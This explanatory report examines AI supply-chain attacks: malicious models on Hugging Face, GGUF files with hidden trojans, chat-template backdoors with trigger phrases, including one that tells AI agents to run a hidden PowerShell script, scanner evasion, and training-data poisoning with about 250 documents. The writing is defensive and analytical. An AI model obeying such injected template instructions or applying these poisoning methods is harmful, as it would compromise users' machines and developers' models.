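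File format and custom code are easier to check, but none of the thirteen model fields in the G7 list covers either. An author who uses CycloneDX to list every file in the folder would reveal both. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* mentions a recommendation from the research firm IDC that comes closer to what is needed. IDC advised in November 2025 that by 2027, 60% of agentic AI systems (those that act with some independence) should have a bill of materials that tracks component sources, approved versions and any executable pieces.

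The loading software can enforce much the same rules without an inventory. According to ThreatRoundup, PyTorch 2.6 and later versions would have blocked the fake Llama's pickle files by default, and the model's Python code could run only if the user had allowed custom code. Strict loaders also reject some harmless models. PickleBall, which restricts the functions a pickle file can use, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in a test cited by Qin and colleagues. Companies therefore make exceptions, and an inventory that recorded formats and custom code could show a security team which of its applications relied on them.

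File size can also reveal a fake model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) describes a supposed language model that consisted of a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. A real model with one billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 gigabytes, roughly 200,000 times as much. The AI inventory includes a model's architecture and size, so a program that compared the declared size with the actual files would have exposed this fake without any outside warning. The fake Mistral would have failed the same test. A tool that only copied the declared size from the model's page would have missed the fake, and an attacker could get past the check by including a real model's weights.

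### Matching a published list of bad hashes

A hash becomes much more useful once somebody has identified a malicious file. On 27 November 2026, Düzgün reported five malicious models in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), including files from an account called Mir2k that hid a Windows trojan. Two days later, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, KIberblick looked up a model on Ollama, another service for distributing models. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the SHA-256 hash of the model's main file matched one in Düzgün's analysis, and its page showed 173 downloads.

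KIberblick made the match from Ollama's list of the model's files, without downloading the model. A company could do the same with its AI inventories if they contained the hashes. It could then locate the attack, in the sense used for the compromised Python packages, by finding the malicious model in its own systems even after the original had disappeared from the hub.

The search can fail for mundane reasons. ReversingLabs published its four file hashes in SHA-1, an older method whose values cannot be compared with SHA-256 values. A company whose inventories used only SHA-256 would have had to find its copies of the files and hash them again. HiddenLayer published SHA-256 values for the scripts and the programs they installed, but not for any weights. The chat-assistant company would have done better to search for the repository's name. If it had hashed only the weights of the fake Privacy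 Filter, it would have found no match and might have concluded that it was safe.

Attackers can also upload the same malicious files again with small changes. The script in the six April repositories HiddenLayer identified had a different hash from the one in the fake Privacy Filter, though the two scripts did almost the same thing. The account behind the fake Llama changed its name within hours, so a search by publisher would have missed the model unless the warning gave both names.

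Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes an autumn 2026 campaign in which Pluto Security found 31 repositories, spread over seven accounts, posing as small test versions of the Qwen2 model. They used the custom-code route to install hidden cryptocurrency miners, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. One copy of the most popular fake was still online when Antipov wrote on 31 October. Because new repositories kept appearing, a single search would not have been enough, as with Log4j and Ultralytics.

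### What scanners catch

A malware scanner inspects the contents of a file, so it can stop a malicious model that nobody has reported yet. An inventory can stop such a model only if the model breaks one of the company's rules. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models and displays the results beside the files. Scanning is the obvious alternative to an inventory for models that are malicious from the start, but it has had mixed results.

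Hugging Face's scan covers pickle files fairly well. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle-based files in popular repositories, and 8,859 of them (about 93%) had a valid scan result. The scan labelled 5,840 of these "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found all of them harmless. Users have little reason to investigate warnings when a third of scanned files carry a caution and the most serious warnings are wrong.

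In a further test by the same group, PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses for pickle files, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it scanned (25.4%). That rate probably overstates the problem for ordinary models because the test included so many awkward cases. It consisted mainly of files that lacked a valid result on the hub, together with the 21 that the hub had already misjudged.

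JFrog's scanner, which Hugging Face added in 2025, was meant to reduce such errors. JFrog says it cut false positives by 96%, but that is the company's own figure and doesn't measure missed attacks. The Next Web (2026) notes that scanning catches known patterns, while the technique used in the two models ReversingLabs found was designed to evade scanning.

PickleScan mainly searches for functions known to be dangerous. The security company Trail of Bits argues that no such list can be complete, because Python has too many libraries. It demonstrated this in September 2025 by uploading a malicious test file to Hugging Face, where the scanners failed to detect it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* proposes allowing only functions known to be safe. The company compiled this list of safe functions from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular repositories. In its own test,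 Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones.

Qin and colleagues got a very different result a year later, when Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it scanned. Their awkward sample can explain only part of the gap. They blame a default list that permits only a few basic Python functions. This does not seem to be the list that Trail of Bits built from 3,000 real models, so the two groups may have tested different settings. Trail of Bits also made its malicious test files by inserting harmful code into clean ones, and a determined attacker may be more inventive.

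Real attackers have got past the hub's scanners, both with the two models ReversingLabs found and with the 10.2-kilobyte fake. The fake stayed online for three days in March 2026 and had 108 downloads. When it was discovered, every scanner on its page either reported no issue or had not finished. None of the three scanners that Qin and colleagues tested could process seven sample files that other researchers had built to evade them.

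Scanners designed for model files do especially badly with custom code. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them, including PickleScan, on the repositories they had collected. The tools reported nothing in the Python code that runs on loading, because they mainly examine the model files and not the scripts beside them. This gap helped the most popular fake Qwen2 model, which was a Python script with no model in it. According to Antipov, it had been downloaded 28,412 times by 28 October, and the hub's automatic checks had not detected it. Pluto Security warned that the download count does not show how many servers were infected.

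General tools for checking Python code cover these scripts, but they mostly flag careless programming. One of them, Bandit, found at least one problem in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. More than three-quarters of its alerts were for "assert" statements, a minor habit that is no sign of malice. A reviewer would have to read many such alerts to find one attack.

Better scanners are possible. Qin and colleagues' own tool, also called DITTO, traces what a pickle file would do without running it, then has a language model judge whether the result looks like normal loading. It detected all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. At that rate, the 9,544 pickle files in their survey would produce about 67 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. However, Qin and colleagues chose the test files themselves, and DITTO does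 not examine separate Python scripts, so it would not have caught the fake Mistral or the fake Privacy Filter.

An inventory is useful alongside a scanner because scanners change. After ReversingLabs' report, Hugging Face updated PickleScan to recognise the kind of file it had missed. The update protected people who downloaded models later, but removing a repository from the hub does not delete the copies already on users' machines. A company that had recorded the hash and location of every model file it downloaded could run the updated scanner on its older files.

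## Models changed after publication

On 22 and 24 November 2026, an account called Mir2k uploaded two models to Hugging Face with a Windows program hidden inside the model files. At first, nothing in the models would start the program. On 26 November, Mir2k edited both files so that the models would output a request for users to run it. A company that had reviewed one of these models before the edit could have downloaded a more dangerous version afterward.

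An inventory is more useful here than it was for the fake Privacy Filter, whose hash always matched. Mir2k's files had one hash on 23 November and a different one three days later.

### A dormant program and a new template

Mir2k used GGUF, a single-file model format meant mainly for people who run models on their own computers. According to Düzgün, a GGUF file begins with a header and a table of metadata, followed by a table that gives the position of each tensor (a block of weights), and then the weights themselves. Software that loads the model uses these positions to find the weights and ignores anything after the last tensor. Mir2k put an 11.47-megabyte program there, and the models still loaded and answered normally. The safetensors format doesn't allow this because its loader requires the listed tensors to fill the file exactly.

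The metadata includes the chat template, which Mir2k replaced in both models on 26 November. The new template added a message that was invisible in the chat window, with an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. If a user copied that line into PowerShell, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and target cryptocurrency wallets.

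Mir2k changed the templates twice that day. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the first version looked for the model at a fixed place in the Downloads folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile for the largest GGUF file. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the edits were about nine hours apart.

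A second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model on 21 and 22 November. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the model's template inserted a false system instruction for any AI agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have done.

Düzgün found both accounts by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day, 1,946 for Mir2k's two and 482 for timdedid's three. The number of victims is unknown and could be far smaller than the download count, because the hub counts downloads rather than people and loading one of Mir2k's models did no harm unless the user also ran the command.

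Faisal reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. That is probably a minimum, because a PowerShell command stands out in a template, but a sentence that steers the model towards bad advice could look like an ordinary instruction.

### Backdoors without changed weights

The method was public well before Mir2k used it. The company Pillar Security described hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. OWASP (2026) scheduled a conference talk on the subject for 6 November, sixteen days before Mir2k's first upload.

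*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler altered template than Mir2k's. It works exactly like the original unless the user's latest message contains a chosen trigger phrase. When the phrase appears, the template places the attacker's instructions at the start of the model's input, ahead of any instructions from the company running the model. The edit takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

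They tried this on eighteen models from seven families. When the trigger was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and the models gave out web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably decline. A company that tested such a model before using it would have found nothing wrong unless it typed the trigger. Filters that inspect users' messages would also have missed the attack, because the harmful instruction comes from the template. The altered files also passed Hugging Face's automated scans.

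The attacks in November were cruder. Mir2k used no trigger, so everyone who chatted with the armed models could see the strange command. The trigger phrase "What is" would come up within minutes of normal use. An attentive user therefore had a fair chance of noticing something odd, though a rare trigger would have mostly removed that chance.

### Three users of the same model

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara all download the model on 23 November, the day after Mir2k uploaded it. The file already contains the dormant program, but the template is still clean. Anna records only the model's name. Ben records its name and the SHA-256 hash of the whole file, but lets his software fetch newer versions. Clara pins the 23 November version, so her software will accept no other.

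| Date | Anna (name only) | Ben (name and hash) | Clara (pinned version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November | Downloads the file with the dormant program | The same | The same |
| 26 November, after the edits | Next download brings the malicious template, and the name still matches | Next download brings the malicious template, and the hash no longer matches | Next download brings the file of 23 November again |
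| 27 November | Düzgün publishes the model's name, so she can find it | The same | The same |
| By 29 November | Hugging Face has disabled the repository, but her copy remains | The same | The same, and a new download of the pinned version fails |

Anna learns nothing until the warning. A search of her inventory then locates the model, one day after the template changed.

Ben could discover the change on 26 November, before anybody published a warning, but only if he or his software compares the hashes. A mismatch would show only that the file had changed. To learn whether the change is malicious, he would have to compare the two files, see that only the template differs, and read the new lines. The PowerShell command would then probably reveal the attack, so the case would count as exposed. But if he assumes that Mir2k has fixed a bug and records the new hash, his inventory will list the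 malicious version as the expected one.

The pin keeps out the malicious template, which would have prompted Clara to run the program. Her file still contains the program, and the file's hash is correct every time she checks it. Her copy is safe only as long as nobody extracts the program. The later PowerShell command looked for the largest GGUF file in the user's profile, so it might have worked on her copy too if she had found the command elsewhere, such as in a forum post, and run it.

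Checking the file's size would have exposed the 10.2-kilobyte fake, but it would not have helped Clara much. One of Mir2k's models had nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes at four bits each, and the hidden program would have added about a quarter of one per cent to that. Even a clean file's metadata could easily account for some of the difference between the expected and actual size. A scan that read the file's tensor table and looked for extra bytes after the last tensor would have found the malware on the first day, but it would not have used the file's inventory entry.

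After the warning was published, the model's name was more useful to Ben and Clara than the hashes. Each of Mir2k's models existed in at least three versions, one with the clean template and two with malicious ones, and each version had its own hash. If a warning listed only the final version's hash, the file from 23 November would not match it, even though that file contained the same program. ThreatRoundup gives a hash of the extracted program, which would not match any whole model file. PyTorch's warning about torchtriton had the same weakness.

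Federal purchasing rules would have made little difference to these users. All five malicious models had names that indicated their safety restrictions had been removed, and Mir2k's account was new. A government supplier probably wouldn't build such a model into a product, though one of its employees might try it on a laptop.

### Hashing only the weights

Ben's hash covers the whole GGUF file, including the template. If he had hashed only the weights, the hash would have stayed the same on 26 November, because Mir2k did not change them.

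The same mistake is easier to make with other formats. Models in safetensors and PyTorch formats usually keep the template in a separate file, tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja. Hashing only the main model file, which would be sensible for GGUF, therefore misses the template, and the G7's AI inventory allows this omission.

CISA lets suppliers leave out files that are not code, so they could omit the template by classifying it as configuration. Fogel and colleagues note that the hubs treat templates as inert configuration. This view is hard to defend technically. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* points out that Jinja, the template language, has loops, conditions and assignments, and that the template for Google's Gemma 4 is a script of about 250 lines that runs every time someone adds a message. A buyer could argue that a template is code and belongs in the SBOM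 even under the present wording.

If an inventory gave the template its own hash, a buyer could also check that hash against a list of approved templates. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face. A security company could review that many and publish the hashes of the ones it considered safe. Any edit, including Mir2k's, would produce a hash that was not on the list, so a buyer could spot it without having seen the earlier version of the model. The list would need constant updating, because every legitimate correction would also be missing from it until someone had reviewed the new template. But reviewing a few thousand short programs is a much smaller job than judging hundreds of thousands of models.

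### The copy on Ollama

Hashes worked better against timdedid, whose model was the one KIberblick recognised on Ollama. The Ollama copy was called "qwen3-1.7b-cyber", while the three models on Hugging Face had names such as "qwen3-cyber-UNCENSORED". A search for the exact Hugging Face names would have missed the copy.

A single hash matched all the copies because timdedid had uploaded the same bytes every time. If timdedid had changed one word of the template for each upload, every copy would have had a different hash. A hash search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

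### Abandoned account names

A model can also change because someone else takes over its name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, showed how an attacker could do this on Hugging Face without breaking into anyone's account.

A model's address on the hub consists of its owner's account name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano found that when an owner deleted an account, anyone could register the account name again and upload a new model at the old address. In their hypothetical example, a company called DentalAI publishes a model that finds cavities in dental images, then deletes its account. An attacker registers "DentalAI" and uploads a malicious model with the same name as the original. Every program that still downloads from that address receives the attacker's model.

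Users might notice that the model was unavailable for a while after the deletion. They get no such warning if DentalAI first transfers its models to another company, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Users' code keeps working, and many never update it. If DentalAI later deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and the old address leads to the attacker's model.

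Saraf and Balassiano tested the method on the cloud services Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each test, they registered one abandoned name and uploaded a model that connected back to their own servers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them. At Google, they reached a container with limited access to the rest of the system. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

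These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed the harmful code. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose owners had disappeared. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano still considered the underlying risk unsolved.

An inventory that listed only the producer and the model's name would look the same before and after such a takeover. A hash would change, as it did for Ben. Pinning to a particular commit would be more effective than it was against Mir2k, because the version that the user pinned was clean. The attacker's new repository would not contain the old commit, so the download would fail. If the attacker had kept the original files and uploaded them again with their history, a user who asked for the old commit would get the old, harmless model.

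Plain names are also useful even if nobody has discovered an attack. A company could check each week whether the accounts of all the producers in its AI inventory still exist. If one is gone, the company can switch to a stored copy of the model before an attacker registers the name. Saraf and Balassiano recommend a similar search through source code, where they found reusable names in default settings, documentation and example notebooks. A complete inventory would save some of that work, but one made from package manifests would omit most of the models.

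The check is harder for customers of a cloud catalogue. Someone who chose a model in Vertex AI may have recorded Google as the supplier. The customer's inventory would then omit the Hugging Face account on which the model depended. Saraf and Balassiano also found models with abandoned names on Kaggle, Google's data-science site.

### Honest changes and missing pins

Honest publishers also change their files after release, sometimes in the same places as Mir2k, which makes a changed file a less reliable warning sign. Palo Alto Networks reproduces the version history of one GGUF repository from TheBloke, a well-known uploader of converted models. Its top entry is a correction to the chat template, followed by five edits to the README. The notes to FoolDev's *Thanatos-27B* record another harmless edit, in which the uploader changed the GGUF metadata label that names the model's architecture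 and left the weights identical to the byte.

A company that monitored these models would have received the following signals:

| Change | Hash of the weights alone | Hash of the main model file | Commit identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k's new template, inside a GGUF file | Same | Changes | Changes |
| A malicious template in a separate file | Same | Same | Changes |
| FoolDev's corrected label | Same | Changes | Changes |
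| An edit to the README file | Same | Same | Changes |

Only the commit identifier, of the three, detects both malicious changes, but it also changes when someone corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation. FoolDev's and Mir2k's edits produce the same pattern in every column, so someone has to read what changed to tell them apart. That takes a few minutes for a template, but it could burden a company with hundreds of models, depending on how often their publishers edit them. A few examples are not enough to estimate that frequency.

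Few users seem to pin their models, judging by the 12% of projects in Yasmin and colleagues' study that stated a version. The instructions on Hugging Face may be part of the reason. The page for Unsloth's *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF*, a converted model from an established publisher, offers commands for several programs. These contain the model's name and a label such as "UD-Q4_K_M", which looks like a version but only selects how strongly the weights are compressed. The Python example for Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* contains only the name. Like Anna, anyone who copies these lines gets whatever the publisher uploaded most recently.

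Saraf and Balassiano show that a developer can pin a model by adding one setting to the Python call, a "revision" value with the commit identifier. For important systems, they suggest keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage, which also protects against a publisher who deletes the model. The hub could include the current commit in its example code, and many developers would then pin their models without thinking about it.

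Pinning a model also blocks corrections. Users who had pinned TheBloke's model before the template was fixed would have kept the faulty one. A sensible compromise, which KIberblick recommends, is to review new versions before moving the pin. In Mir2k's case, even a quick look at the new template would probably have been enough.

### Models behind an API

Many companies never download a model. They send text to a provider's server through an API, a programming interface, and receive the answer. The provider can replace the weights, compress them to save money, or edit the chat template, and the customer has no file to check for changes.

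If the company with the chat assistant switched to a hosted model, its inventory could list the provider and the model's name. It would have to mark the hash as unknown because it wouldn't have the file, so the entry would stay the same even if the provider changed the model. Some providers offer dated version names, which let customers keep requesting the same model. This is a kind of pinning, but customers have to trust the provider because they cannot check which model is running under that name.

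In its 2026 guidance, CISA generally expects a new SBOM for every new version or update. It acknowledges that cloud services change so often that a stream of SBOMs might overwhelm the services' producers and operators, and suggests that producers could instead offer snapshots through an API. It leaves open whether cloud services need extra SBOM elements of their own. The guidance contains no rule about when a provider must tell customers that it has changed a model.

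Customers can look for changes themselves by asking the model test questions. Suppose the company asks 100 randomly chosen factual questions each week, and the model normally answers 90% correctly. Chance will often move the score by about three percentage points, so a drop to 85% is weak evidence of a change. With 2,000 questions, chance will usually move the score by less than one point, and the same drop would be hard to attribute to chance. A test of this size could detect the drop in accuracy if the provider switched to a much weaker model, but, like a changed hash, it would not show the cause.

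Test questions are much less likely to reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger. Fogel and colleagues found no measurable decline in their altered models when the trigger was absent, so average scores would not expose the backdoor. The company would have to include the trigger in its tests by luck. If the trigger appeared in one of every 10,000 ordinary messages, a set of 500 test messages would have about a 5% chance of including it. The company would need about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance, and it would still have to notice the bad answer.

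The provider is in a much better position because it has the files. It could put the hashes of the current weights and template in the kind of snapshot that CISA suggests, and the customer could save a copy every day. The customer could not verify the hashes, but it would at least learn that something had changed. If the provider later announced that a version had been compromised, the customer could use its saved copies to find and check the conversations from the days its assistant had used that version.

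## Poisoned training data

Training data has an older version of the problem with abandoned account names on Hugging Face. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address decides what people download from it. Text datasets have a related weakness because they draw on pages that almost anyone can edit or publish. An attacker can use either weakness to poison the data before anyone trains a model on it.

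### Buying part of an image dataset

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, consists of about five billion image addresses on the web, with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy concerns also discourage maintainers from redistributing such collections. Each user therefore runs a program that downloads whatever is at those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list.

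By the time someone downloads a dataset's images, some of the domains hosting them have expired, and anyone can buy those domains. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, checked ten image datasets and found that between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in each were on expired domains. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. They call this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

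New datasets had the same problem. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, someone could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

Even a much smaller share can be enough to poison a model. In a test on their own machines, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, counting more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

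They found no sign that anyone had done it. One domain in CC3M, an older dataset, had changed hands and now served different pictures, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

### Timing an edit to a snapshot

Text datasets often include Wikipedia, whose editors usually remove vandalism quickly. But developers train on periodic snapshots. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, the English edition started one on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a predictable order. The researchers could therefore estimate when a snapshot would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker who made an edit just before that moment could get it into the snapshot, where it would stay even after an editor corrected the live page.

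The researchers estimated that such an attack could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They based this on past editing records and made no edits themselves, and they expected blocks on the attacker's accounts to keep the real figure lower. Smaller editions were often more exposed, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages they examined.

Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that moderators revert about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. The delay works much like the cooldown PyPI recommends for new packages.

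### Hashing the list or hashing the images

LAION-5B did come with hashes, but they covered the text of each address and caption, not the image. An attacker who bought a domain could replace every picture on it without changing any of them. A hash of each image would have changed. The two methods give these results:

| What happens | Hash of the address list | Hash of each item |
|---|---|---|
| A website owner resizes an image | Same | Changes |
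| An attacker replaces an image after the maintainer hashed it | Same | Changes |
| An attacker replaces an image before the maintainer hashed it | Same | Same |
| A malicious edit gets into a Wikipedia snapshot before anyone hashes it | No address list | Same |

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the researchers gave the most popular download program an option to check them. That option matters because two older face datasets already had image hashes, but most of the popular programs for downloading them ignored the hashes. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

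Suppose the company with the chat assistant wants the assistant to recognise products in customers' photographs. The company trains an image model on images downloaded from a public list of 3.3 million web addresses, the size of the CC3M dataset. An attacker has bought domains that host 330 of the images, or 0.01%.

An agency's SBOM requirement could bind the company, but not the volunteers who maintain the list or the new owner of the domains. The required SBOM would also leave out the dataset. The AI inventory would include the dataset's name and a hash, but if the hash covered only the list, it would match and the company would miss the attack.

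With a hash for every image, the download program could block the attack by automatically rejecting the attacker's 330 pictures, but it would also reject a great many harmless ones. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again after five years, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. If the company got the same result, it would have to discard 1.8 million changed images or find the 330 bad ones among them, about one in 5,500. A hash that ignores small changes to a picture would save most of the harmless images, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

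Checking for changes in domain ownership narrows the search better. The researchers looked in CC3M for domains that hosted more than ten images, served changed files and appeared to have a new owner. Only three met all these criteria. One was the site with the advertisements, and the other two still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and had re-encoded their pictures. Three domains are easy to check by hand, but an attacker who spread the images over many small domains would escape this filter.

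### 250 documents

Item hashes don't help if the poison was there from the start, as on a web page an attacker wrote. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be hard to achieve for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

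The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of clean text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

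Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text.

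By the end of training, the increase was above 200 for every model size with 250 documents, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If poisoning had required 0.1% of the training text, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model.

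The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

The 250-document result has limits. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and measure. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers were limited less by the number of documents than by the difficulty of getting any particular page into a developer's training set.

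### What later experiments found

Several studies from 2026 addressed these open questions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model operating a computer run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining text, and the backdoor survived clean training at every later stage. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the more effective type of trigger.

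But it needed far more poisoned text than the gibberish attack did. With the weaker trigger and 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens, the model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting any success in 32 attempts. That is slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used to make a 13-billion-parameter model reliably produce nonsense. The 1.4% figure is rough because it comes from a single training run, but it supports the warning in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that 250 documents may not be enough to teach a leading model to steal data.

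Studies conflict on whether later training removes the effects of poisoning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning, but a similar stage made almost no difference in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Findings on model size also conflict. Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger in larger models, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after clean instruction training. They had planted a mild preference for one company over its rival, which ordinary training may remove more easily than a fixed response to a trigger. All these models were small by commercial standards, so the results don't support confident predictions about commercial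 models in either direction.

Graf and colleagues also measured the obstacle that Anthropic described. They simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove poor-quality text. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated accounts could do.

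More clean data does dilute poison that only makes a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. A developer who finds a few hundred bad pages therefore has little reason to worry about general quality, but still has to check whether the pages contain a backdoor.

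### Poison in the public crawls

Some website owners already use tools that serve false or meaningless text to the programs that collect training data, usually as a protest against AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for their output in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It found 564 distinct documents from three sites in the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, and one earlier page in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset made from Common Crawl.

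This shows that deliberate poison gets into real training data, but it does not show that the poison has harmed a model. The documents were not built around a trigger, and all three sites belonged to the tools' developers.

Filters did little to stop the most convincing poisoned data. A service called Poison Fountain produces code that looks normal, but 66.5% of the samples the researchers checked by hand contained errors. The standard filters for one code dataset, which check whether code is well formed but not whether it is correct, accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

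Poison Fountain also writes a new response to every request, so a published hash of one response would not match what another crawler received from the same address, and searching an inventory by hash would fail. Zhang and colleagues instead traced the text through Common Crawl's records of which addresses it visited and when.

### What a useful dataset entry would contain

A dataset entry could help locate poison only if it led to at least three facts about each item: its hash, the domain it came from and the date it was collected. The G7 dataset fields leave out the date. The hash would show whether two developers held the same file. If researchers announced that an attacker had bought a domain on 1 May, a developer could search for items from that domain and ignore any collected earlier.

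At 64 characters each, hashes for five billion images would take up 320 gigabytes, which is too much to store in an SBOM. The developer could keep them in a separate file, with the domains and dates, and put a single hash of that file in the SBOM. If an attacker later replaced an image, it would no longer match its hash in the file, and if somebody altered the file to hide the change, the file would no longer match its hash in the SBOM. A hash of the list is therefore useful, provided that the list contains hashes of the items.

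Domains also have limits, because the comments that Graf and colleagues studied would appear under the host site's domain, perhaps that of a respectable newspaper. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers flag pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of the same page from different dates to find newly added text. Developers could do both before training, when removing a document takes almost no effort.

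The US government and its partners recommended some of these records in CISA's *AI Data Security* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the guidance recommends hashes and signed ledgers of changes to the data, where developers can add entries but not rewrite old ones. It also recommends that dataset providers formally certify that their data is free from compromise.

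Probably no one could honestly sign that certificate for text from the open web. If the ordinary documents in the 13-billion-parameter experiment had been as long as the poisoned ones, the model would have trained on about 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have had a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

### Removing the data and retraining

Suppose a warning names a domain, and a developer's records show that 250 of its pages went into a base model. Deleting those pages cleans the dataset for the next model but does not change the existing one, because training has already spread their influence through its weights. Graf and colleagues note that repairing the model may require retraining it from scratch.

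Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could in principle go back to one from before the poison. This would preserve very little of the training if the poisoned documents were scattered at random, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, because the first of 250 would appear, on average, 0.4% of the way through. It would preserve more if the poisoned data came in a late stage, but the developer can tell when it came only if it recorded the order in which it fed data to the model.

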